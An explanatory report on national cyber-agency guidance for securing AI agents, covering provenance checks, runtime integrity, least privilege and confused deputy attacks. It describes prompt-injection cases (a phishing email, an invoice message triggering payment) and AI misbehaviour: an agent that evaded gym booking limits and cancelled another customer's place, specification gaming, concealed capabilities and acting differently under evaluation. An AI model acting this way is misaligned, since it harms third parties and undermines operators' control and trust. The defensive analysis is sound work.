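# Security requirements for deploying AI agents: provenance, runtime integrity and attack surface

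## AI agents and the agencies that issue security guidance

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is any function, service or program that the agent can call to read data or act, such as a mail account, a calendar or a payment system. Since 2023, national cyber agencies have published guidance on building and running AI systems securely, and the most recent documents deal specifically with agents. Three concerns recur: where the models, data and software components come from (provenance), whether a running agent is still the one the organisation approved and behaves accordingly (runtime integrity), and what an attacker can reach through it (attack surface). Nearly all the advice is voluntary, even where it is worded as a requirement.

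### The parts of an agent

A plumbing company might use an agent to handle its bookings. The agent reads the company's inbox, finds a free slot in the calendar, books the visit and replies to the customer. The company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent in its own environment. The developer who built the agent and the vendor who sold it may be two other firms.

The core of this agent is the model, which takes in text and produces text. The operator's instructions are a standing text included with every task ("book visits on weekdays only, never quote a price"). Memory holds notes from earlier tasks, such as which customer has a dog. The data sources are the inbox and the customer list, the tools are the functions that send a message or create a calendar entry, and the credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that identify the agent to the mail and calendar services.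 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote with five partner agencies in 2026, lists much the same parts and adds planning workflows, the routines that break a goal into steps.

Suppose a customer writes that her tap leaks and that she is free on Thursday. The software around the model joins the instructions, any relevant notes from memory and the customer's message into one text and feeds it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up Thursday in the calendar. The software carries out this request with the stored credential, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model then outputs a request to book ten o'clock and, after one more round, a reply to the customer. Ordinary software, rather than the model, turns each output into an action, so an operator can add a check between the output and the action.

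A person can still disregard a chatbot's mistake, whereas the booking agent's mistake sends a plumber to the wrong address. Tools also give attackers a way in, because the agent reads whatever anyone sends to the inbox. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker needs no password and only has to email the company, because the agent already has the necessary access.

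### Some security terms

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a function computes from a file. The same file always yields the same hash, and any change to the file yields a different one. For hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The plumbing company can therefore check the model file on its server by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published.

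The developer computes a digital signature from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the file was sound to begin with, because a developer can hash or sign a model that somebody has already corrupted.

An access token is a string that a service issues to a program, which presents it with each request instead of a password. Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. According to ASD's ACSC, organisations make theft easier when they never change their tokens, share one among several agents or store them carelessly.

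Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. A calendar bot breaks this rule if it can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person who asked. The definitions of *least privilege* collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include the limit on access but not the limit on time. The same is true of the definition in *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ.

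Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, whatever network or system it comes from. Older designs guarded the edge of the office network and trusted whatever was inside. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues, rejects trust based solely on network location or on who owns the device. Under zero trust, the calendar service checks the booking agent's identity and permissions even when the request comes from the company's own server.

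Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the sender had no authority to give one. A crude example would be a message to the plumbing company that ends "and cancel all other visits this week". It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's message as a single text.

### Three questions about one agent

Provenance, for an agent, is a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or software component came from and what anyone has done to it since. The main definition in NIST's *provenance* entry covers the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a system or component, together with its data. A narrower definition in the same entry, which NIST uses in its software development practices for generative AI, covers only the source of data. (NIST warns in its *Glossary* that readers should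 not take such entries as official or preferred definitions.) A supplier who documents only the training data meets only the narrower definition. Establishing provenance for the booking agent means checking whether the model and the calendar connector came from the firms whose names they carry, and whether anyone altered them on the way.

Runtime integrity means that a running agent is the approved code, model and configuration and stays within its approved behaviour. For the plumbing company, this means that the agent answering mail this morning is the one it tested last month, with the same instructions, and still does only what the company allowed. Attestation, which gives another party cryptographic evidence of which code and configuration a system is running, helps show that the agent is the approved one. It does not show that the agent is behaving as approved, because an injected message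 can make the agent cancel a week of visits without changing any files or their hashes.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send it input, read it, alter it or take control of it. NIST's *attack surface* entry places these points on the system's boundary, which is harder to draw for an agent than for most software because any text the agent reads is a point of entry. At the plumbing company, the harm a stranger with an email account could do depends on what the agent's credential opens. He might spoil some bookings if it opens one calendar, or read the payroll if it opens every mailbox in the firm.

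Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The company may have a signed model from a reputable developer and still find that an employee has rewritten the instructions. Or it may run the agent exactly as approved but have given it far too much access.

### Who writes the guidance

Much of the guidance comes from six cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom (NCSC-UK), and two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is a civilian agency within the Department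 of Homeland Security that helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The other five are signals intelligence services or parts of one; NCSC-UK, for example, belongs to GCHQ. These services know of attacks that they do not make public, so readers may have to accept a recommendation without seeing the evidence for it.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It writes technical standards and guidelines but has no power to inspect or fine the companies that use them.

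### Guidance, standards, directives and laws

Guidance is advice, and ignoring it breaks no rule. The agencies generally state this in a disclaimer. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which eight other agencies signed, ends with one saying that the document imposes no requirements, that all actions under it are voluntary, and that existing legal obligations still apply.

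A standard states requirements precisely enough for somebody to check a product or an organisation against them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), for example, publishes baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. A firm has to meet such requirements only if it claims conformity, or if a contract or a law demands it. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* belongs to a series that is voluntary for businesses and has no statutory authority. However, the US Department of Defense writes another NIST publication, on protecting sensitive government information, into its contracts, so its contractors have to comply.

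A binding directive is an order from an agency to organizations over which it has legal authority. CISA issues such directives to civilian agencies of the federal executive branch under a 2014 statute. Those agencies must carry them out, but a private business, such as a plumbing company, can treat them as good advice. A law comes from a legislature and binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it.

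### From the 2023 guidelines to October 2026

NCSC-UK and CISA released the first of the joint documents, NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in late November 2023. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the guidelines, while NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* reports 18 countries. NCSC presented them as the first of their kind to be agreed globally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, all companies that the advice concerned, were among the contributors.

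The guidelines follow the life cycle of an AI system through design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They mainly address the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. NCSC and its partners explain that users further down the supply chain seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, so the provider should take responsibility for their security and tell them about any risk it cannot remove. Most of the recommendations are worded as if the reader has already complied ("you apply least privilege principles"), which makes it hard to tell minimum requirements from ideals.

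The guidance already covers all three concerns. On provenance, it recommends that providers compute and share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. They should also treat third-party models as untrusted code, scanning them and running them in isolation, because loading a model file can let an attacker execute commands on the machine. On runtime integrity, providers should watch for sudden and gradual changes in behaviour, and treat a major change to data, model or prompts like a new version of the product. On attack surface, they should restrict what an AI component can do if it needs to trigger actions such as changing files. This last point takes up one bullet in a list. In 2023 the typical system answered questions, and components that took actions were a special case.

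Later documents moved towards the organisations that run AI systems, and then towards agents:

- January 2024: *Engaging with artificial intelligence*, from ASD's ACSC with CISA and other partners, summarised the main threats for organisations that use AI.
- April 2024: *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the NSA's AI Security Center with CISA and others, addressed organisations that run, in CISA's description, "externally developed AI systems".
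- January 2025: the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI.
- May 2025: *AI Data Security*, from the NSA and partners, dealt with the data that organisations use to train and operate AI.
- December 2025: CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies issued the principles for AI in operational technology.
- 30 April 2026: the NSA announced the Five Eyes guidance on adopting AI agents, as Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reported the next day.
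- October 2026: US practices followed for incidents that agents cause.

### The principles for operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers in a power station, a water treatment plant or a building's fire system. The December 2025 principles tell owners of critical infrastructure to understand AI, to consider whether a given OT use justifies it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. German and Dutch agencies and the FBI signed them alongside the Five Eyes. The principles also cover AI agents, which they define more broadly than usual as any software that uses AI or machine learning models to decide and act on its own, with or without a language model.

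CISA and its partners classify uses of AI by layer, using a common model of industrial networks. Predictive models typically sit in the lower layers, near the sensors and controllers, where they might flag an anomaly. Language models typically sit in the business network above and may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies' firmest statement is that owners should "almost certainly" not use language models to make safety decisions, because these models can fabricate plausible answers. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property, and the agencies hold that humans remain responsible for it.

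Most of the advice limits what a faulty or hijacked AI system could do to the plant. Owners should push data out of the OT network to the AI system, so that the system never needs a standing connection into the network. They should set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. They should ask vendors for information on where the models run, the ability to switch AI features off, and a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The guidance illustrates careful adoption with a hypothetical company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before adopting AI, the company writes down the targets that would justify the purchase (25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs) and the conditions, including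 that false alarms stay rare.

The main safeguard for AI that controls equipment directly is a human in the loop, but the agencies acknowledge that trouble can escalate before staff notice it. They therefore advise owners to limit active control by AI without such a human, though they do not advise against it altogether. They also ask owners to keep a "known good state" they can return to, and to continue refining their models with new plant data. Both requests are sensible, but they conflict because every refinement produces a model that nobody has yet approved. Owners cannot simply rely on a standard either. The agencies list three ETSI documents but concede that international AI standards broadly suit office IT and not industrial plant. They also leave open whether the tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for operational technology.

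## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 on adopting AI agents

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The NSA (2026) had announced it a day earlier, so some accounts date it to April. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it is the first Five Eyes cyber guidance specifically about AI agents. It is about 30 pages long and is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

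The guidance is not binding. The NSA encourages organisations to adopt the measures, and a disclaimer at the end describes the material as general and rules out liability for any loss from relying on it. The agencies sometimes use stronger language, however. CISA (2026) told its subscribers to "read and implement" the guidance, and the agencies call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites".

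### The central advice

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and so put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

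For the plumbing company, resilience would mean that staff can still take bookings by phone when the agent fails. Reversibility would mean keeping a copy of the calendar so that someone can restore a week of cancelled visits. Containment would mean that the agent can open the calendar but not the payroll. All of this takes time or money, which firms usually buy agents to save. The agencies suggest looking at alternatives first, including dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

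The Five Eyes agencies also argue that organisations should handle the security of agents within their existing cyber security, rather than set up a separate discipline. AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. An organisation that already manages identities, monitors its network and rehearses its response to incidents can extend that work to agents. An appendix lists 18 prerequisites for adopting an agent, few of which are specific to AI. The list includes strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and a tested plan for incidents.

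This argument is convincing for limiting damage, since an expired credential stops a hijacked agent just as it stops any other program. It is less convincing for the agent's decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents, and that an agent may act differently on two prompts that look identical. An auditor who wants to know why an agent approved a payment may therefore be unable to reproduce the decision.

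### Five categories of risk

The agencies put privilege risks first. An agent's access rights determine how much damage it can do if it makes an error or an attacker takes control of it. These rights tend to be too broad from the start, as with an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also spread between agents, because an attacker who compromises one agent can affect another that fully trusts it. The agencies also count theft of an agent's credentials as a privilege risk.

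Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another firm without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can reach account functions that should require a fresh check each time, because the agent relies on authorisation decisions it stored earlier. The attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation has not separated its agents properly.

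Behaviour risks are the ways an agent may act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable. One is specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies add that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

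Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies describe a group of agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail and produce invented results, which other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. No single bug causes the failure, so testing each agent separately might not reveal it.

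Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish responsibility for an error. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each has made a small part of the decision and may have its own log. Investigators may be unable to establish which agent caused the error or who in the organisation should answer for it.

The categories overlap, and one of the agencies' examples seems to be in the wrong place. Under behaviour risks, they describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the group allowed to request this. Since the agent did as it was told, the fault lies in its excessive access and the lack of any check on who was asking, which are matters of privilege and design.

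### How the guidance divides the work

The agencies arrange their recommended practices by phase and name the main readers for each.

| Phase | Main readers | Number of practices | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Prompt structure, points of human control, identity, layered defences |
| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 | Testing, input filters, logging, third-party components |
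| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 | Threat modelling, governance, progressive deployment, guardrails, isolation |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 | Monitoring, checks on outputs, human approval, privileges |

Another 14 practices, mostly for researchers and security specialists, deal with future risks such as the lack of good evaluations.

An operator who read only the last two phases would miss the rule that agents must not change their own privileges, the allow lists of tools, and a scheme for approving high-stakes actions. The guidance puts all three in the development phase, the first in a passage on third-party components, although they depend at least partly on how the operator configures the agent. The agencies partly address this by suggesting that operators consult the earlier phases when they choose an agent. The plumbing company cannot redesign a product that it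 buys, but it can ask the vendor whether the agent can extend its own access, and buy a different one if the vendor does not know.

### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file for its debugging output. In the simplified version that UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* gives students, the compiler also updates the billing records, so the operating system lets it write to the billing file, which ordinary users cannot change.

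The attacker names the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler can write to that file. Because it can, the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler has authority from both the user and the system, and the check does not determine which of the two applies.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a simple version for agents. An employee asks her company's agent for everyone's salaries. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for its administrative work, so it fetches the figures. The attack succeeds because the agent uses its own permissions to carry out her request, and the remedy is for the agent to act only with her permissions.

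That remedy would not be enough in a case from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment service executes the request. The user may well have the right to make payments, in which case comparing her permissions with the agent's would not reveal the problem. To stop the payment, the restriction has to stay attached to the task whenever one agent hands work to another.

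Agents are also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler because an attacker does not need to issue a command and can instead place a request in a document. The model's response to that request depends on the rest of the prompt and partly on chance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. The model is therefore unlikely to reject the request, and an agent is prone to accept whatever another agent sends it.

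### The procurement agent

The agencies' own example of a confused deputy is an agent that manages procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. They do not match their practices to the steps of the attack, but each step has at least one practice that bears on it:

1. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Least privilege would break this link. So would the advice to use separate agents for separate functions, because the agent that writes to vendors could then not approve payments.
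2. The organisation evaluates these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation at a central point for every request, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly. Strict controls on handoffs would help here, as would confirming critical facts against several sources. Authenticating the agents to one another would not, since the messages really do come from the procurement agent.
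4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. Vetting third-party components, keeping an allow list of tools and validating what each tool returns all make this harder.
5. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Human approval of every high-impact action would stop the payments, provided that the reviewer looks at who is receiving the money.
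6. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation takes longer to notice. Recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved would help, as would comparing its reports with independent logs.

The first practice matters most, because the check on every request depends on it. If a central service checks only whether the procurement agent may approve payments, it will allow the attacker's payments along with the genuine ones, because the organisation has given the agent that right. To help against this attack, the service has to check the content of each request, such as the account that will receive the money.

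Common software for building agents does not do this by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can call, but none automatically checks whether the operator has authorised the values the model puts into a call. To simulate a compromised model, he gave LangChain a fixed output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried out the call. ScopeGate, a filter he had written, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

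The filter also blocked all 48 variants that Mellafe Zuvic had designed to get past it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These results are encouraging, but he is a single independent researcher who tested his own tool with simulated payments, and an earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. A list of accounts would also only partly protect the procurement agent. It would stop a payment to a stranger, but not a harmful change to a contract or an inflated payment to an existing vendor that stayed below the limit. Each new vendor would also need an entry on the list, and that entry must not come from the agent.

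The agencies' practice of requiring cryptographic signatures on authorised commands has a similar weakness. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment in which four agents (a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor) used signed tokens tied to particular tasks. When the attacker held the signing secret, the tokens alone did not contain the attack, but an independent check of each action against policy did.

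### Progressive deployment

Progressive deployment means starting an agent with little access and autonomy, and extending both as the operator learns how it behaves. At first the operator may confine the agent to a restricted set of functions or to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm. People continue to oversee the agent as it gains independence. The operator evaluates the agent continuously and uses the results to decide whether to extend or reduce its access.

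The plumbing company might begin with an agent that drafts replies for a person to send. If the drafts are good, the agent could book visits in one plumber's calendar, and later in everyone's. If it then starts booking two visits for the same hour, the company would return to the previous stage.

The agencies leave the operator to decide how long each stage should last and how many mistakes are too many. The operator would have to base these decisions on evaluations, but the agencies have little confidence in the current methods. Small changes in wording can alter the results, which only partly reflect real conditions. A month without incidents is weak evidence if the agent behaves differently under evaluation, or if nobody attacked it that month. Removing access is more dependable because it limits further harm whatever caused the failure. It cannot repair irreversible harm, so the early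 stages need to exclude actions that cannot be undone.

### When a person must approve

The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. A good reason for this, which the agencies do not state, is that a message that can persuade an agent to make a payment can probably also persuade it that the payment is routine. The rule therefore works best when the ordinary software around the model enforces it, for example by holding every payment of a given kind until a person approves it.

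Operators should classify actions by likelihood, potential impact and reversibility to decide which to hold back. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They single out requests to delete logs, which a person should review first, presumably because an intruder would want to remove the traces of an attack.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents all run on the same model, they offer less protection than several people would, because a message that misleads one agent may mislead the rest.

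In their guidance on deployment, the agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This seems to contradict the rule, because the agent judges which cases are uncertain. The two are compatible if the agent can add to the cases the operator has marked for approval but can never remove any.

Approval also takes people's time. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but they do not say how many requests one reviewer can properly examine. If the procurement agent sends someone three hundred payments a day, that person will probably start approving them without reading them, and the attacker's payment will go through with the others.

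### A gym booking without an attacker

In August 2026, ABC News reported an incident in Australia that involved no attacker or malicious insider. A man the broadcaster called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use websites, email and other services, and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead.

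Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent discovered that customers could cancel each other's reservations in the booking system, and it removed the person in first place. Andrew told it to undo this, but it could not put the person back.

On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) presented the incident as an example of the goal misalignment and specification gaming that the May guidance describes. Andrew's request was part of the problem, because he could move up only if somebody ahead of him dropped out. The agent had no obvious legitimate way to do what he asked except to wait.

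The evidence for this is thin. It comes from Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products. Nobody has specified which version of the model he used. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. Neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer responded to a request for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

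If the account is accurate, it shows a weakness in the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, but the method the agent chose caused harm. Least privilege would have helped only if Andrew had confined the agent to the gym's normal booking functions, because the excessive access was a fault in the gym's system. Requiring his approval for any action affecting another customer would have prevented the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval particularly where an agent deals with other users or third-party services. It also warns organisations with online services that agents may quickly find and exploit their flaws, and advises them to scan their software for flaws and authenticate users properly.

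### Missing priorities and immature methods

The agencies do not rank their 108 practices for the four phases. They give the bullets on limiting an agent's privileges no more weight than the one on saving log storage space. They come closest to setting a priority when they call strict adherence to least privilege critical. They also do not define "low-risk", "high impact" or "moderate stakes", so two companies could classify the same task differently and both claim to follow the guidance. No single document could set a threshold for high-impact payments that suits both a plumbing company and a defence ministry. The agencies could still have named ten practices to adopt first. Such a list would most help small firms without security staff, which are least able to draw one up themselves.

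A more serious problem is that the guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, yet on the same page it states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. Agents in these sectors might do only low-risk work, such as booking meeting rooms. But the agencies also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation that followed the central advice would never assign to an agent. Perhaps they expect many readers to ignore that advice and want to limit the damage. If so, it would have been better to say this openly and to mark the practices that apply only to those readers.

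The guidance is also inconsistent about whether the limit is temporary. The introduction recommends "only" low-risk tasks, while the conclusion advises organisations to begin with them. On 24 July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice that recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope, which is closer to the conclusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still has the stricter wording. Operators who want to move an agent on to more sensitive work will therefore find conflicting advice in these texts.

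Some of the practices also depend on methods that do not yet work reliably. The agencies recommend interpretability tools, which are meant to reveal how a model reaches its decisions, to "ensure" that people can observe an agent's reasoning, though elsewhere they describe that reasoning as opaque. They also recommend scoring each agent's trustworthiness and detecting differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, but do not explain how to do either. They claim only that filters and other input controls can partially mitigate many common risks.

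The agencies acknowledge gaps in the security tools for agents and describe the relevant standards as immature. They say gaps in evaluation can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Lists of known threats may also be incomplete, because existing frameworks concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and industry reports concentrate on the misuse of platforms, so both may miss some attacks unique to agents.

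These admissions suggest, though the agencies do not say so, that an operator with little time or money should start with the controls that do not depend on the model. Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, separation between systems and a human check on payments limit the harm even when the model misbehaves. Trust scores, adversarial training and monitoring an agent's reasoning work only as well as someone can predict or interpret the model's behaviour.

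## Provenance of data, models and components

An operator can check the origin of an agent's parts before switching the agent on, and the result does not depend on how the model later behaves. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to vet third-party components. Three other documents by the same agencies and their partners give fuller advice on how to do this, as does a fourth by the cyber agencies of the G7 countries.

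### What the agencies recommend

The oldest is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with six other agencies. It treats a model as software that, like any other, may contain flaws or malicious code. The agencies advise operators to confirm the origin and integrity of every file with digital signatures and checksums such as hashes, and to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure zone before it reaches the business network. Confusingly, one of their examples is encrypting model files to protect their integrity as well as their secrecy. Encryption hides a file's contents but does not show who made the file.

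A year later, the agencies addressed data in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). A model learns its decision logic from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the logic. The agencies' main recommendation is a signed, append-only ledger. If someone permanently crops a training image, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change, signed by the person who made it. Before each training run, the organisation verifies the ledger's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails. The agencies concede that organisations may need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only ledger.

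The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published its supply chain guidance on 16 October 2025. In March 2026, seven foreign agencies joined a revised version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which covers data, models, software, hardware and third-party services. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) highlights one addition, the advice to quarantine and test data before adopting it. The guidance also lists questions to ask vendors, such as how they verify that a saved model is not compromised.

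In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The four documents compare as follows:

| Guidance | Record | Sign | Verify | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, April 2024 | A catalogue of trusted data sources | No separate advice | Signatures and checksums of all files | Hashes and encrypted copies of each release, with the keys stored elsewhere |
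| Data, May 2025 | Where data came from and its path through the system | Original datasets and every revision | Hashes at download, the ledger before each training run | The ledger |
| Supply chain, March 2026 | Suppliers and components, in bills of materials | No separate advice | Hashes and signatures, then tests in quarantine | A registry of approved model versions |
| G7 list, May 2026 | Models, datasets, software, data flows and security measures | The bill of materials | Model files, against the hashes in the list | A new version of the list after each change |

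All of this guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged organisations to review the data guidance, and the G7 agencies call their minimum elements "not mandatory".

The data guidance is the most demanding of the four. A signed ledger is a reasonable requirement for a developer who trains models from scratch. But the plumbing company might fine-tune a model once, on a few thousand conversations, and would get most of the benefit from a read-only folder and a list of hashes.

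### Checking three downloads

Suppose the plumbing company runs its booking agent on its own server. It needs an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. It also wants a dataset of sample conversations for fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further for a particular job. Finally, it needs a software package that connects the agent to the calendar.

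The employee in charge starts by writing down who should have published each item, taking the names from the developers' own websites because a name in a public repository is weak evidence of who published an item. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that model names need not be unique. The owner of a name can also change. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that an attacker could register the name of a deleted account on Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of models, and put a different model at the old address. Software that fetched the model by name would then have downloaded the attacker's version.

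The person deploying an agent downloads the data, models and components to an isolated machine. Before opening any file, she computes its hash and compares it with the one the publisher gives. A mismatch means that the file was damaged or swapped in transit. The check doesn't detect a swap by an attacker who controls the page listing the hash, because he can publish the hash of his own file.

#### The model's signature

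In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model consists of many files, and signing each one separately would not show whether any were missing. The tool therefore hashes every file and signs a list of the hashes. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file alongside the model. To verify the model, a user runs the same tool, which recomputes the hashes and reports any file that has changed or is missing.

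The developer can sign with its own private key or use Sigstore, a free public service. Sigstore lets the developer log in with an existing account, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign as the developer.

A signature can be valid even if it comes from a stranger, so the employee has to tell the tool which identity she expects. This is why she wrote down the publishers' names beforehand. If she accepted whatever identity the signature contained, an attacker could sign his own model and it would pass verification.

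Adoption is still uneven. NVIDIA, which helped develop the tool, began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but Hugging Face did not require signatures when the tool came out. A small operator may well find a model that has a published hash but no signature. The operator can still use the model but should record that it is unsigned.

#### The dataset

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses from which users download the images or texts. Some of the domains expire after the curator makes the list, and an attacker can buy one and put new content at the listed address before a user downloads it. The NSA and its partners call this split-view poisoning. They report that gaining enough control of a dataset for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60.

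If the curator recorded a hash of every item when making the list, the employee's software can check each download against its hash and discard any that have changed. This works well if the original item was clean. It fails for data that a developer collects straight from the web, because no curator has recorded a hash of an earlier version. For such data, the agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and they advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

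In the example, the conversations come from a university as a single file, without a hash or signature. The employee reads a sample, computes a hash and signs the file herself, as the agencies recommend for any dataset when it enters the organisation. The company can later use her signature to check whether anyone has altered the file since it arrived, but not to verify what the university did before then.

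#### The package's build record

Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the package that users install. Someone may review the public source code carefully and still install a package that contains different code. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, the published release files contained a malicious build script that was missing from the public source repository. Friedman and Leiserson note that investigators traced the attack to one contributor, who is still anonymous.

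A build record addresses this gap. It states which source code and which build process produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that OpenSSF maintains, grades how far one can rely on such a record:

- Level 1: the record exists, but it may be incomplete or easy to forge.
- Level 2: a hosted build service, rather than the programmer's own computer, runs the build and signs the record.
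- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, so that a malicious build cannot forge its record.

SLSA Level 0 provides no guarantees. Version 1.2 of SLSA, from late 2025, added a separate set of levels for how developers manage source code. The main JavaScript and Python package repositories have accepted signed build records since 2023 and 2024 respectively, but do not require them.

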